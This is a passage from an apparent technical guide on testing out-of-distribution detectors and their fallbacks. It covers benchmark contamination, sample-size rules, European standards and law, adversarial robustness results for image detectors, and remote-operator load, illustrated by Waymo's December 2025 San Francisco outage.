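Developers can get an earlier indication of how the detector will handle new kinds of out-of-distribution input by leaving out one known kind at a time. They tune the detector on the others, test it on the omitted kind, and repeat this for each kind. If performance on a kind drops sharply when it is left out, the detector's earlier performance on that kind depended on having seen examples of it.

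### When the OOD test set contains familiar inputs

A test can also fail because the supposedly unfamiliar inputs are familiar. Balachandran (2026) describes such a case in *Decodable but Not Detectable*. When he checked a detector on a collection of scanned documents, its AUROC was 0.326, considerably worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. In about two thirds of the comparisons, the detector rated a supposedly OOD document as more familiar than an in-distribution one.

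The test used memos as the unfamiliar class, but the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. The detector measured distance from this reference data, so it correctly scored memos as familiar, and the test counted those scores as errors.

Balachandran then deleted the memos from the training and reference data and retrained the models. The AUROC for the same class rose to 0.911. The AUROCs of two standard detectors also rose, from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest-neighbour distance. In a quicker check, he kept the original model and replaced the memos with advertisements, which were not in its training data, and the AUROC was 0.936.

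He also proposed a warning sign that doesn't require retraining. If a simple classifier given the labels separates the suspect class almost perfectly from the others, but no detector scores above 0.65, the class may have leaked into the reference data. In 52 constructed cases, this rule found 18 of 20 leaks and raised one false alarm in the 32 clean cases. The cases shared four networks, so they are much weaker evidence than 52 independent cases.

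Balachandran made a more reliable, direct comparison by removing only the suspect class from the detector's reference data and running the test again. The best AUROC was between 0.25 and 0.78 with the class included, and between 0.81 and 1.00 without it. This comparison can reveal a leak, but the model was still trained on the suspect class, so the higher score is not a fair estimate for new classes, which would require a model trained without that class.

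The problem does not seem to be widespread in standard image benchmarks. Balachandran checked 24 common pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets for the warning sign and found it once, for a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. He found no leak there and attributes the sign to the similarity of the two datasets. The risk is greater when a team builds its own test by picking a difficult class from its data.

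Mislabelled test images cause a related problem. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), who found that in some widely used OOD test sets for ImageNet, more than half the images showed objects from the familiar classes. When a detector correctly accepts such an image, the test counts it as a missed detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues released a hand-cleaned test set called NINCO.

Both mistakes made detectors look worse than they were. Contamination can also make them look better than they are, for instance when developers tune a detector on images that later appear in the test. The shuttle's designers should search the training recordings for beds, remove near-identical images shared by the training and test data, and have a person look at every OOD image the detector accepted.

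### How many tests are enough

Suppose a detector misses a share p of the inputs it should flag. The chance that it catches all of n such inputs, chosen independently, is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, it would catch all 300 inputs in a test only 4.9% of the time. So 300 tests without a miss support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 1%.

For other numbers of tests, the upper limit is

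p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

This approximation, called the rule of three, lets the shuttle's designers calculate the smallest test that could support each limit in their specification.

| Hazard | Tolerable misses | Tests needed if none is missed |
|---|---|---|
| The shuttle leaves the campus roads | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Fog cuts visibility below 100 metres | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| The model overlooks a person in low sun | 1 in 20 | 59 |
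| The model overlooks a porter pushing a bed | 1 in 50 | 149 |
| The model loses sight of an ordinary pedestrian | 1 in 10 | 29 |

In the last three rows, a test counts only if the model makes the error. The model overlooks a person in 5% of low-sun encounters, so collecting 59 oversights takes about 1,180 encounters. At 400 encounters a year, that would take almost three years, so the designers have to stage most of the encounters. They can't test on the oversights they used to set the threshold, because the threshold already fits those.

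Each miss increases the number of tests required. To support a limit of 1%, the designers need 299 tests with no misses, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. They should fix the number in advance, because a team that keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough is more likely to approve a bad detector than the calculation allows.

The detector must also be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One that misses 1 in 200 inputs meets a limit of 1 in 100, but it would miss at least one input in 78% of tests with 299 inputs. A detector needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 2,800 to have a 90% chance of passing with no misses. A detector that meets the limit but isn't perfect is more likely to pass a longer test that permits a few misses.

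If the 300 inputs are video frames from only ten encounters, the designers have closer to ten independent tests, and ten tests without a miss only support an upper limit of 26% on the miss rate.

The calculation applies only to the mixture of inputs in the test. If 300 inputs are divided equally among six kinds, each kind has 50, and 50 tests without a miss support an upper limit of 5.8% on the miss rate for that kind. The test supports no limit for a kind that never appeared, so a detector could pass all 300 tests and still miss every person on crutches if the test included none.

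Even if the test covers the right kinds of inputs, it can't practically confirm that a risk is very small. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take about three million independent tests without a miss. For risks that small, designers need other evidence, such as a proof that the braking controller works, or a second safeguard that shares no parts with the detector.

### What standards and law require

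Four documents are particularly relevant to cars and aircraft in Europe. They differ in legal force, and none sets a miss rate that every OOD detector must meet.

**EASA's machine-learning guidance.** EASA's rules are still a proposal. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency published a first draft in November 2025, took comments until March 2026, and had not published its responses as of September. EASA describes this proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that address the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 15. A second proposal is to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

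Until the rules are final, developers work with EASA's concept paper. Under earlier editions, they should include a check that inputs stay within the ODD, and add protection, such as a backup, where too much risk remains after assurance of the model. The June 2026 edition also covers more advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, so the system may not be able to fall back on a person.

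*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) observes that the guidance sets high-level objectives but offers limited help in turning assumptions about how the whole system operates into evidence about its machine-learning component. For example, an aircraft may be allowed to land in light rain although its vision model's operational design domain covers only dry weather. Developers have to notice the mismatch and provide a fallback.

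ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. A typical case is a camera dazzled by low sun. Manufacturers must identify conditions that could lead to harm, reduce the risk from known ones, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for new ones after release. They set their own acceptance criteria and must justify them. The standard leaves the method of reducing risk open, and a detector with a fallback is one option.

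**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, applies the same kind of reasoning to AI components in road vehicles. It calls for a structured argument that the AI system is safe enough, backed by evidence about its data, design and testing. It also covers safety measures during operation. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

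**Article 15 of the EU AI Act** requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their environment. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness but doesn't require them in every system. It doesn't mention OOD detectors. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions.

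These duties don't apply yet. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, a change to the law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. One reason, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026), was that the technical standards companies would rely on were not expected to be complete until late 2026.

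The Act will apply directly to medical devices, which could include the skin-lesion classifier. For motor vehicles and civil aviation, it relies mainly on those industries' own laws to add the requirements. A company that builds both a medical classifier and a driverless shuttle may therefore have to satisfy different authorities with different documents, even if both products use the same detector.

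### What an approver should ask for

The rules let designers set the limits, so an approver has to judge the designers' reasoning as well as their results. Designers usually present this reasoning in a safety case, which Hodge and colleagues describe as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. A safety case starts from what the whole system must do to be safe and derives requirements for each component.

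Hodge and colleagues criticise papers that treat a detector's accuracy as if it were the system's safety. A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still cause serious harm in the remaining 1%. They also cite Ramakrishna's observation that safety cases tend to follow general patterns, which don't show how evidence about the machine-learning component affects the safety of the whole system.

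A safety case for a system with an OOD detector therefore needs separate claims about the detector, the routing rule and the fallback, as well as a claim about how they work together. For the hospital shuttle, an approver could ask for the following.

| Claim | Evidence to ask for | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The specification covers the hazards | A signal, a miss limit and a response for each hazard in the risk analysis | No signal for pedestrians whom the model never lists |
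| The detector stays within its limits | Misses and false alarms for each kind of input, counted by encounter, including secret kinds | A single AUROC for all kinds together |
| The routing rule gives the right response in time | Forced flags, simultaneous flags, an unknown flag and an unplugged detector, with the longest delay in each case | An average delay |
| The fallback is safe when it takes over | Crawling and stopping in the fog, glare and rain that trigger the flags | Tests on clear days only |
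| The parts work together | Runs with and without the detector, and a count of joint failures | Separate failure rates multiplied together |
| The evidence applies to the system in use | Matching version numbers for the model, detector, threshold and routing rule | A model that the designers retrained after the tests |

The claims depend on one another. If the crawl controller relies on a laser scanner that fails in fog, even a detector that finds all fog only switches the shuttle to a controller that can't see. If the routing software takes two seconds to react, neither the detector nor the brakes can make up for the delay. An approver should therefore trace at least one hazard through the whole system. For low sun, that means following the glare from the camera to the brightness score, the flag, the crawl controller and the point where the shuttle stops, and measuring how long each step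 takes.

The approver should also ask what the designers assumed without testing. For example, by allowing ten false-alarm stops a month, they assumed that a stopped shuttle is safe. That may be true on a quiet campus road but not at the ambulance entrance.

If evidence for one condition is missing, the approver doesn't have to reject the whole system. Hodge and colleagues note that engineers often respond to weakly covered conditions by narrowing the ODD. For example, the shuttle's designers may have recorded only 40 oversights in low sun, all of which the detector caught. That supports a miss rate below 7.2%, but the specification allows only 5%. The approver could let the shuttle run on the condition that it stays parked during the hour after sunrise and the hour before sunset until the designers have recorded at least 19 more low-sun oversights and the detector has caught them all.

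## Testing against deliberately altered inputs

The rule of three assumes that inputs are drawn at random. If a detector misses 1 in 1,000 of the inputs it should flag, those misses will rarely harm a system that encounters such inputs at random. But an attacker can search for an input that the detector misses and use it every time.

Small, deliberate alterations to an input can defeat a detector. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022) tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with outlier exposure. It distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 photographs with an AUROC of 91.1%. They then altered each CIFAR-100 photograph to raise the network's confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 1% of its range. The AUROC fell to 0.9%, which means the detector rated the altered photograph as more familiar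 in about 99 of 100 comparisons with a CIFAR-10 photograph.

On natural images, a detector's score tends to go up as the content gets stranger. An attacker can move the score while leaving the content almost as it was. There are three things an attacker might want:

- to alter a familiar input so that the model gets it wrong and the detector still accepts it;
- to alter an OOD input so that the detector accepts it;
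- to alter a familiar input so that the detector flags it, which could keep the hospital shuttle standing still all day.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that deliberately altered inputs come from a different distribution than ordinary ones, so statistical tests can find them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and concluded that the differences the detectors relied on were not intrinsic to altered inputs. Many of the ten failed even against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

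### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that there is a limit to how much easier it can be to detect that someone has tampered with an image than to identify what the image originally showed.

A classifier and detector are together robust at distance ε on an image x with correct label y if they accept x and label it y, and if they either reject or label as y each image within ε of x. A classifier without a detector can't reject images, so it is robust only if it labels every image within ε of x as y. Distance could mean the largest change to any pixel value, or the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

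**Theorem.** If a classifier with a detector is robust at distance ε on some share of inputs, one can build a classifier without a detector that is robust at distance ε/2 on at least the same share.

The new classifier works in two steps:

1. Run the original classifier and detector on the input. If they accept it, return their label.
2. If they reject it, search within ε/2 of the input for any image that they accept, and return that image's label. If there is none, guess.

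**Proof.** Suppose the original system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker submits x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x. If the system accepts x̂, the label is y, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an image the system accepts, because x is such an image and lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The system accepts x′, so the label must be y.

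Suppose inputs are points on a number line, where 0 is a familiar input of class A and 10 is one of class B. The original system labels everything below 1 as A and everything above 9 as B, and rejects the rest. It is robust at distance 8 on both inputs, because moving either one by up to 8 never produces the other's label. If an attacker moves 0 to 4, the original system rejects the altered input. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted points only below 1, and correctly answers A.

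Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes every bit three times, the receiver can detect two errors in a triple but correct only one.

The search makes the new classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can move up or down by up to four steps, there are 9^3072 images to consider.

### From a robust classifier to a robust detector

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same label to every image within ε/2 of it.

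**Proof.** Suppose the classifier outputs y everywhere within ε/2 of x. The detector then accepts x. Let x̂ be any image within ε of x that the detector also accepts, and let ŷ be its label. The classifier must output ŷ everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ lies within ε/2 of both, so its label is both y and ŷ. Therefore ŷ = y.

On the number line, a classifier that switches from A to B at 5 is robust at distance 4 on both familiar inputs. The detector built from it accepts only numbers below 1 or above 9, which gives us back the system we started with.

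Tramèr states the converse for any metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs, and under some metrics no such point exists. For example, if distance is the number of changed pixels, no image lies halfway between two images that differ in one pixel. The usual distances between images do have midpoints.

The first construction keeps the original accuracy on unaltered images, but the second rejects every one on which the classifier isn't robust, which can be a large share of normal inputs.

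### Checking published claims

Reviewers can use the theorem to check a detector's claimed robustness without attacking it. Suppose a paper reports that a classifier and detector together handle 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255 of its range. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists, though it may be very slow, with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known accuracy against changes of that size was about 79% without extra training data.

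He applied this check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the limit

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (classification error + false-alarm rate + miss rate)

One CIFAR-10 detector had error rates of 5%, 20% and 19%, which add up to 44%, so its accuracy was at least 56% against changes of Euclidean size 4. The best known classifier reached 10% accuracy against changes of size 2.

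Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The table shows six results, and its last two columns give accuracy on altered images.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Claimed with the detector | Best known classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.9 (Euclidean) | at least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (Euclidean) | at least 75% | 30% |
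| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel value | at least 80% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel value | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per pixel value | at least 7% | 5% |

The first row can't be right, because a change of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a handwritten digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could replace a 3 with a real 8. The last row is much less suspicious. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but this one is ahead by only two percentage points.

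Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks designed without regard to the detector. Stronger attacks later broke a number of these detectors.

The theorem doesn't prove any of the twelve claims false, since a classifier with unlimited computing time might be that robust. Tramèr doubts it, because a lack of data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training on altered images already reaches 100% accuracy on altered versions of the training set, but accuracy falls on altered versions of new images. The construction needs no extra data, since it only uses the finished detector differently. A detector that passes this check by a wide margin would therefore also be a breakthrough in classification, and deserves the same scrutiny as a claim of one.

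Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the factor of two closely. Tramèr reported a proven accuracy of 39% for a classifier against changes of 4/255 and 37% for a detector against changes of 8/255. When both sizes were doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. A detector can therefore protect against changes about twice as large as a classifier can, with similar accuracy.

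### Where the theorem stops

The theorem covers small changes to familiar inputs, where the size of a change must be measured by a true distance. It doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign, because one step in the proof adds two distances, and that step fails for patches. A sticker in the top corner of an image and another in the bottom corner are each a small patch, but together they don't form a small patch.

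It also leaves out the second kind of attack, in which an attacker gets an unfamiliar object accepted as a familiar one, such as a chimpanzee as a dog. An unfamiliar object has no correct label among the model's classes, so ruling out this attack requires a separate guarantee beyond robust classification around familiar images.

### Capping confidence around an unfamiliar input

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced a training method called GOOD that limits how confident a network can become anywhere near an OOD image. GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which passes a lower and an upper limit for every pixel value through the network and calculates limits for every number in every layer.

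Suppose an image has two pixel values, a and b, both 0.5, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A layer computes the logits of two classes as 2a − b and a + b. The first must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, and the second between 0.8 and 1.2. The second can therefore exceed the first by at most 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0, which caps the confidence at 73%. The true maximum is 69%, because the first logit reaches 0.2 only when a is 0.4, while the second reaches 1.2 only when a is 0.6. A cap computed this way is never below the true maximum, but it gets looser as such gaps build up from layer to layer.

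For more classes, let u_kl be the upper limit on how far logit k can exceed logit l. Then

confidence ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl)

GOOD lowers this cap during training on a large set of outlier photographs. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence stayed below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10%. A network trained with ordinary outlier exposure also had low confidence on the original picture, but became overconfident once an attacker altered it.

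Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise such caps with a guaranteed AUROC, which counts every OOD image at its worst possible confidence. For a network that reads house numbers, it was at least 97.3% on all four OOD collections in their main comparison, with changes of up to 0.03. CIFAR-10 was harder. Enforcing the cap on every outlier gave a guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% against CIFAR-100, but the AUROC on unaltered images fell to 70.0%, from 84.3% with ordinary training. Some of the outliers showed CIFAR-10 objects, so the network could satisfy the cap only by losing confidence in familiar images as well. Enforcing it on only the easiest 80% of outliers raised the AUROC on unaltered images to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 42.3%.

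### A separate certified detector

Bitterwolf and colleagues reported almost no loss of accuracy, but they compared networks of the same fairly shallow design. Deeper networks are more accurate, but interval bounds are too loose for them.

In 2022 the same three researchers got around this by splitting the work, in a method called ProoD. A small network, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability s(x) that an input is familiar. An ordinary deep classifier gives each class y a probability q(y | x). With K classes, the system's final answer is

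p(y | x) = s(x) q(y | x) + (1 − s(x)) / K

If s(x) is low, every class gets a probability close to 1/K, whatever the classifier's output. Since q can't exceed 1, confidence near x is at most 1/K + s_max (K − 1)/K, where s_max is the upper limit on s in that neighbourhood. Only the small network that computes s needs a certificate for this bound to hold. With ten classes and s_max = 0.2, confidence can't exceed 28%, even if the attacker has pushed the classifier's own confidence to 100%.

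The table shows Meinke and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD images and changes of up to 0.01. They retrained GOOD with a different outlier collection, which partly explains why its figures differ from the 2020 ones.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, under attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 90.0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 91.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
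| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 76.7% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |

ProoD loses almost no accuracy, and its last two figures are so close that a better attack could do little more damage. In the same study, attacks on two earlier defences without certificates, ACET and ATOM, showed them to be much less robust than their published results had suggested.

But the guarantee is weak. Random scores would give an AUROC of 50% even under attack, while ProoD's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 was between 9% and 22.5%. The guarantee was higher on larger photographs of animals, at 57.5% against flowers and 67.4% against aircraft. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method, including theirs, can give a useful bound on the error rate at a fixed threshold under attack. ProoD also needs suitable outliers for training, and it doesn't protect familiar images.

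### Results from 2025 and 2026

Detectors without certificates have improved from a very low base. *RODEO* (2025), which trains on generated outliers, had an AUROC of 83.0% in one OOD test and 0.0% under attack. Also training on altered images lowered the first figure to 75.6% and raised the second to 37.8%.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a method that avoids retraining. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of an input and takes the median. It then raises the median for inputs that already look familiar and whose scores barely change. Stoica and colleagues altered OOD images to look familiar and familiar images to look OOD. With CIFAR-10 images and changes of 8/255, the first attack cut the AUROC of maximum softmax probability to 3.8% and of energy to 3.2%. ROSS kept the AUROC between 51% and 59%, depending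 on the underlying score. Even the best version missed 82% of the altered OOD images at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole, which is the weakness Tramèr found in earlier evaluations. A supplement covers attacks tailored to ROSS.

The latest certified work returns to familiar images. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin, the gap between a classifier's highest output and the next highest. Suppose that moving the input by some Euclidean distance moves the outputs by at most L times that distance. To change the label, an attacker has to close the original margin and open a new one, and a change of size ε can shift the difference between two outputs by at most √2 L ε. So

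new margin ≤ √2 L ε − original margin

A detector that flags every input with a margin of √2 L ε or less catches every successful attack of size up to ε.

On a CIFAR-10 network built so that L is 1, this caught all the attacks, as it was guaranteed to. The false-alarm rate was 10.5% for changes of size 0.1, 31.5% for 0.3, 58.5% for 0.5 and 95% for 1.0. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph, moves each pixel value by less than 1% of its range.

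Tramèr's converse would need only half the margin, which at size 1.0 means 58.5% false alarms instead of 95%. Its guarantee is weaker, because it protects only the images that the detector accepts unaltered and counts the others as failures from the start. An attacker could take an image that the detector would have rejected and alter it until the detector accepts it with a wrong label. For the shuttle, the original image would have caused a needless stop, but the altered one could cause a collision, so the stronger guarantee may be worth the extra false alarms.

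No useful value of L is known for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate it near each input. Their detectors caught every attack in the main CIFAR-10 test, with about 30% false alarms at size 0.1 and 93% at size 0.5. Between 62% and 83% of those detections met the conditions for a certificate. But checking the conditions requires the unaltered image, which is available only in testing, so nobody can tell whether a certificate covers a particular input once the system is in use. Training the classifier on altered images cut one detector's false alarms at size 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%. The detector improved because the classifier did, which fits Tramèr's result.

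A detector can also stay within a certified limit on false alarms while missing almost every OOD input. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested a detector with such a limit by moving the features of each OOD input towards those of the nearest familiar input. The false-alarm rate stayed within the limit at every distance tested, but the detection rate fell from 61.5% to 21.6% when the features moved a quarter of the way, and to 0.4% when they moved three quarters of the way.

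### Planning an attack test for the shuttle

The designers first have to decide what an attacker could change. An attacker who can tamper with the camera's data might alter every pixel slightly, and the certificates cover this case. Someone on the pavement is more likely to put up a printed pattern or shine a light at the lens, and no result in this section bounds the harm from those attacks.

The testers should know the model, the detector, the threshold and the routing rule, and should attack the whole system, because defeating the detector is not enough if the model still identifies the person in the road. They should count missed people and forced stops separately. They should also report the number of attempts and the computing time, because a failed attack may only mean that they stopped too early. The shuttle's designers can't use the rule of three on these results, because repeated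 attempts by one method are not independent tests.

If the designers claim robustness to small changes, the approver can compare the claim with the best published classifier's robustness to changes half that size. The specification should also say whether to accept or reject an altered image that the model still reads correctly. Tramèr's definition allows either, while *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises earlier detectors for treating altered images as OOD. If a shuttle stops for every altered image, anyone who can alter its images can keep it from moving.

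## Operating the detector and its fallback

False alarms can also keep a shuttle from moving, even without an attack. Each one takes up some of the fallback's time. If the fallback is a person, a few false alarms cause short delays, but many create a queue of vehicles or patients waiting for an answer that is usually "carry on". The people answering come to expect each alarm to be false. If the delays grow long enough, the company suspends the service or someone turns the warnings off.

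### How many people a fallback needs

The number of operators a fallback needs is roughly the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes. For example, suppose 1,000 vehicles in a hypothetical fleet each send 0.5 requests an hour to a remote operator, and an answer takes 30 seconds on average. The 500 requests create 4.2 hours of work every hour, which occupies about four operators.

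A team of four would fall steadily behind, because the work requires 4.2 people. The table gives the waits for larger teams, calculated with a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive at random.

| Operators on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Eventually all | Keeps growing |
| 5 | 62% | 22 seconds |
| 6 | 33% | 5 seconds |
| 8 | 7% | 0.6 seconds |

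Eight operators should be plenty if the vehicles send their requests independently, but flags often arrive together because they share a cause, such as fog or a faulty software update. If a shared event raises the rate to 10 requests an hour per vehicle, handling them would keep about 83 operators fully occupied.

With eight operators on duty, who can answer 960 requests an hour, the fleet nearly stops. Suppose each vehicle stands still until it gets an answer, then drives for six minutes on average before its next request. Each vehicle then sends ten requests per hour of driving, so the operators can keep only about 96 vehicles moving. The other 904 stand still, each for nearly an hour at a time. More than half the fleet has stopped within six minutes of the start.

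An annual average would barely reflect this surge in requests, because ten hours at the higher rate would raise the average only from 0.5 requests an hour to 0.51. Designers therefore need to calculate the load during the worst shared event they expect, and decide what a vehicle does when nobody answers its request.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car may first request confirmation from a remote agent that it can cross, and it waits for the answer.

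The cars could recognise dark signals and had a rule for crossing, so the request for confirmation was an extra check on a known condition, not the output of a pure OOD detector. But the request went to a person, as a flagged input can, and that routing failed as the calculation above would suggest.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to its California regulator. The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. The power cut also reached the company's own facilities, so it began calling cars back to the depot at about 3 PM. At about 5 PM, requests rose far above their usual volume and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 PM.

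Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops happened away from dark signals, and some were due to ordinary traffic. A city account, SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, gives a figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to count stops as cars.

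The same account reports that staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. The event that stopped the cars therefore also delayed the people trying to get them moved. A separately staffed emergency line would avoid this delay.

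Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The request rate is not public. If, for illustration, each car made 10 requests an hour and each request took an agent 30 seconds, the 829 cars alone would have occupied 69 agents.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the confirmation rule dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. This is plausible, since at the same invented rate a fleet of 50 cars would keep only about four agents busy. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, so their ability to handle the intersections was not the main problem.

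Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Such an alert can be fast. In the invented fleet, for example, requests would jump from about eight a minute to 167 after the shared event, too large a rise to be chance. Waymo can also mark a whole region as blacked out. The company told a city hearing that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an agent at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

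Sending one answer to the whole fleet removes the queue, but a wrong answer then reaches every car. Designers should make such an instruction expire after a set time and still have each car check that the intersection is clear.

Another remedy is a default response when nobody answers. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, says Aurora's driverless trucks make a safe manoeuvre in that case, such as pulling off the freeway. This keeps the truck from blocking a lane if it has somewhere to go. Hundreds of vehicles looking for parking in a gridlocked city may not find any, so a company also has to act early to stop sending vehicles into the area.

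Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. It is unclear whether Waymo's changes are enough. San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards in July 2026 after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026). That gridlock may have had a different cause from the outage.

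### How people handle the cases they receive

People who get many false alarms tend to respond to later alarms more slowly or not at all, which nurses and engineers call alarm fatigue. A low false-alarm rate doesn't prevent it if real cases are rarer still. The hospital shuttle's specification allows two needless stops a month for unknown laser-scanner outlines, or 24 a year. If the detector makes all 24 and also catches two real oversights a year, the operator finds nothing wrong in 24 of 26 cases.

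Nobody outside the companies can say how well remote agents cope with this. Seven US companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need remote help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate an error rate from the few known mistakes.

One of those mistakes happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary finding by the US transport safety board, describes it:

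1. A Waymo car without passengers came towards a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop.
2. The car sent a remote agent the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. The agent answered "No".
4. The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

The car had already responded correctly, and the fallback reversed that response. In the outcome tree, this is a flagged input on which the fallback was wrong. The incident shows how much can depend on one word from someone who has only just received the case, but it isn't evidence of fatigue, because the board has not determined why the agent made the mistake.

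Waymo says its cars can reject an agent's advice, which protects against advice that conflicts with what the car can measure, such as a path through a cyclist. It protects less well against a wrong answer to the question the car couldn't settle. A mistaken "yes" keeps the car waiting for a minute, while a mistaken "no" sends it past children, so a routing rule could accept "yes" from one agent but require a second agent to confirm "no".

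Remote agents usually work without much context. Waymo told the same Senate inquiry that its agents don't watch any particular car. They take a request from a shared pool, spend seconds on it and return to the pool. Waymo scores agents on both correctness and handling time, and supervisors review a sample of their cases. Tired agents can log out, and the system gives their work to others.

Answering faster can make operators less accurate, especially during a burst. If the invented fleet's operators cut their answers from 30 seconds to 10, the shared event would occupy 28 people instead of 83, but each would have a third of the time to notice a stop arm. Gao and colleagues describe a related trade-off in robotics: fewer human interventions may reduce costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety. Designers can measure operators' accuracy under load by mixing recorded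 cases with known answers into the live queue, as long as no vehicle acts on the operators' answers to those cases.

### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

A refusal can also cause problems when there is plenty of time. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used a Google system to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They found that clinics with limited resources had difficulty producing photographs that met the model's thresholds for image quality.

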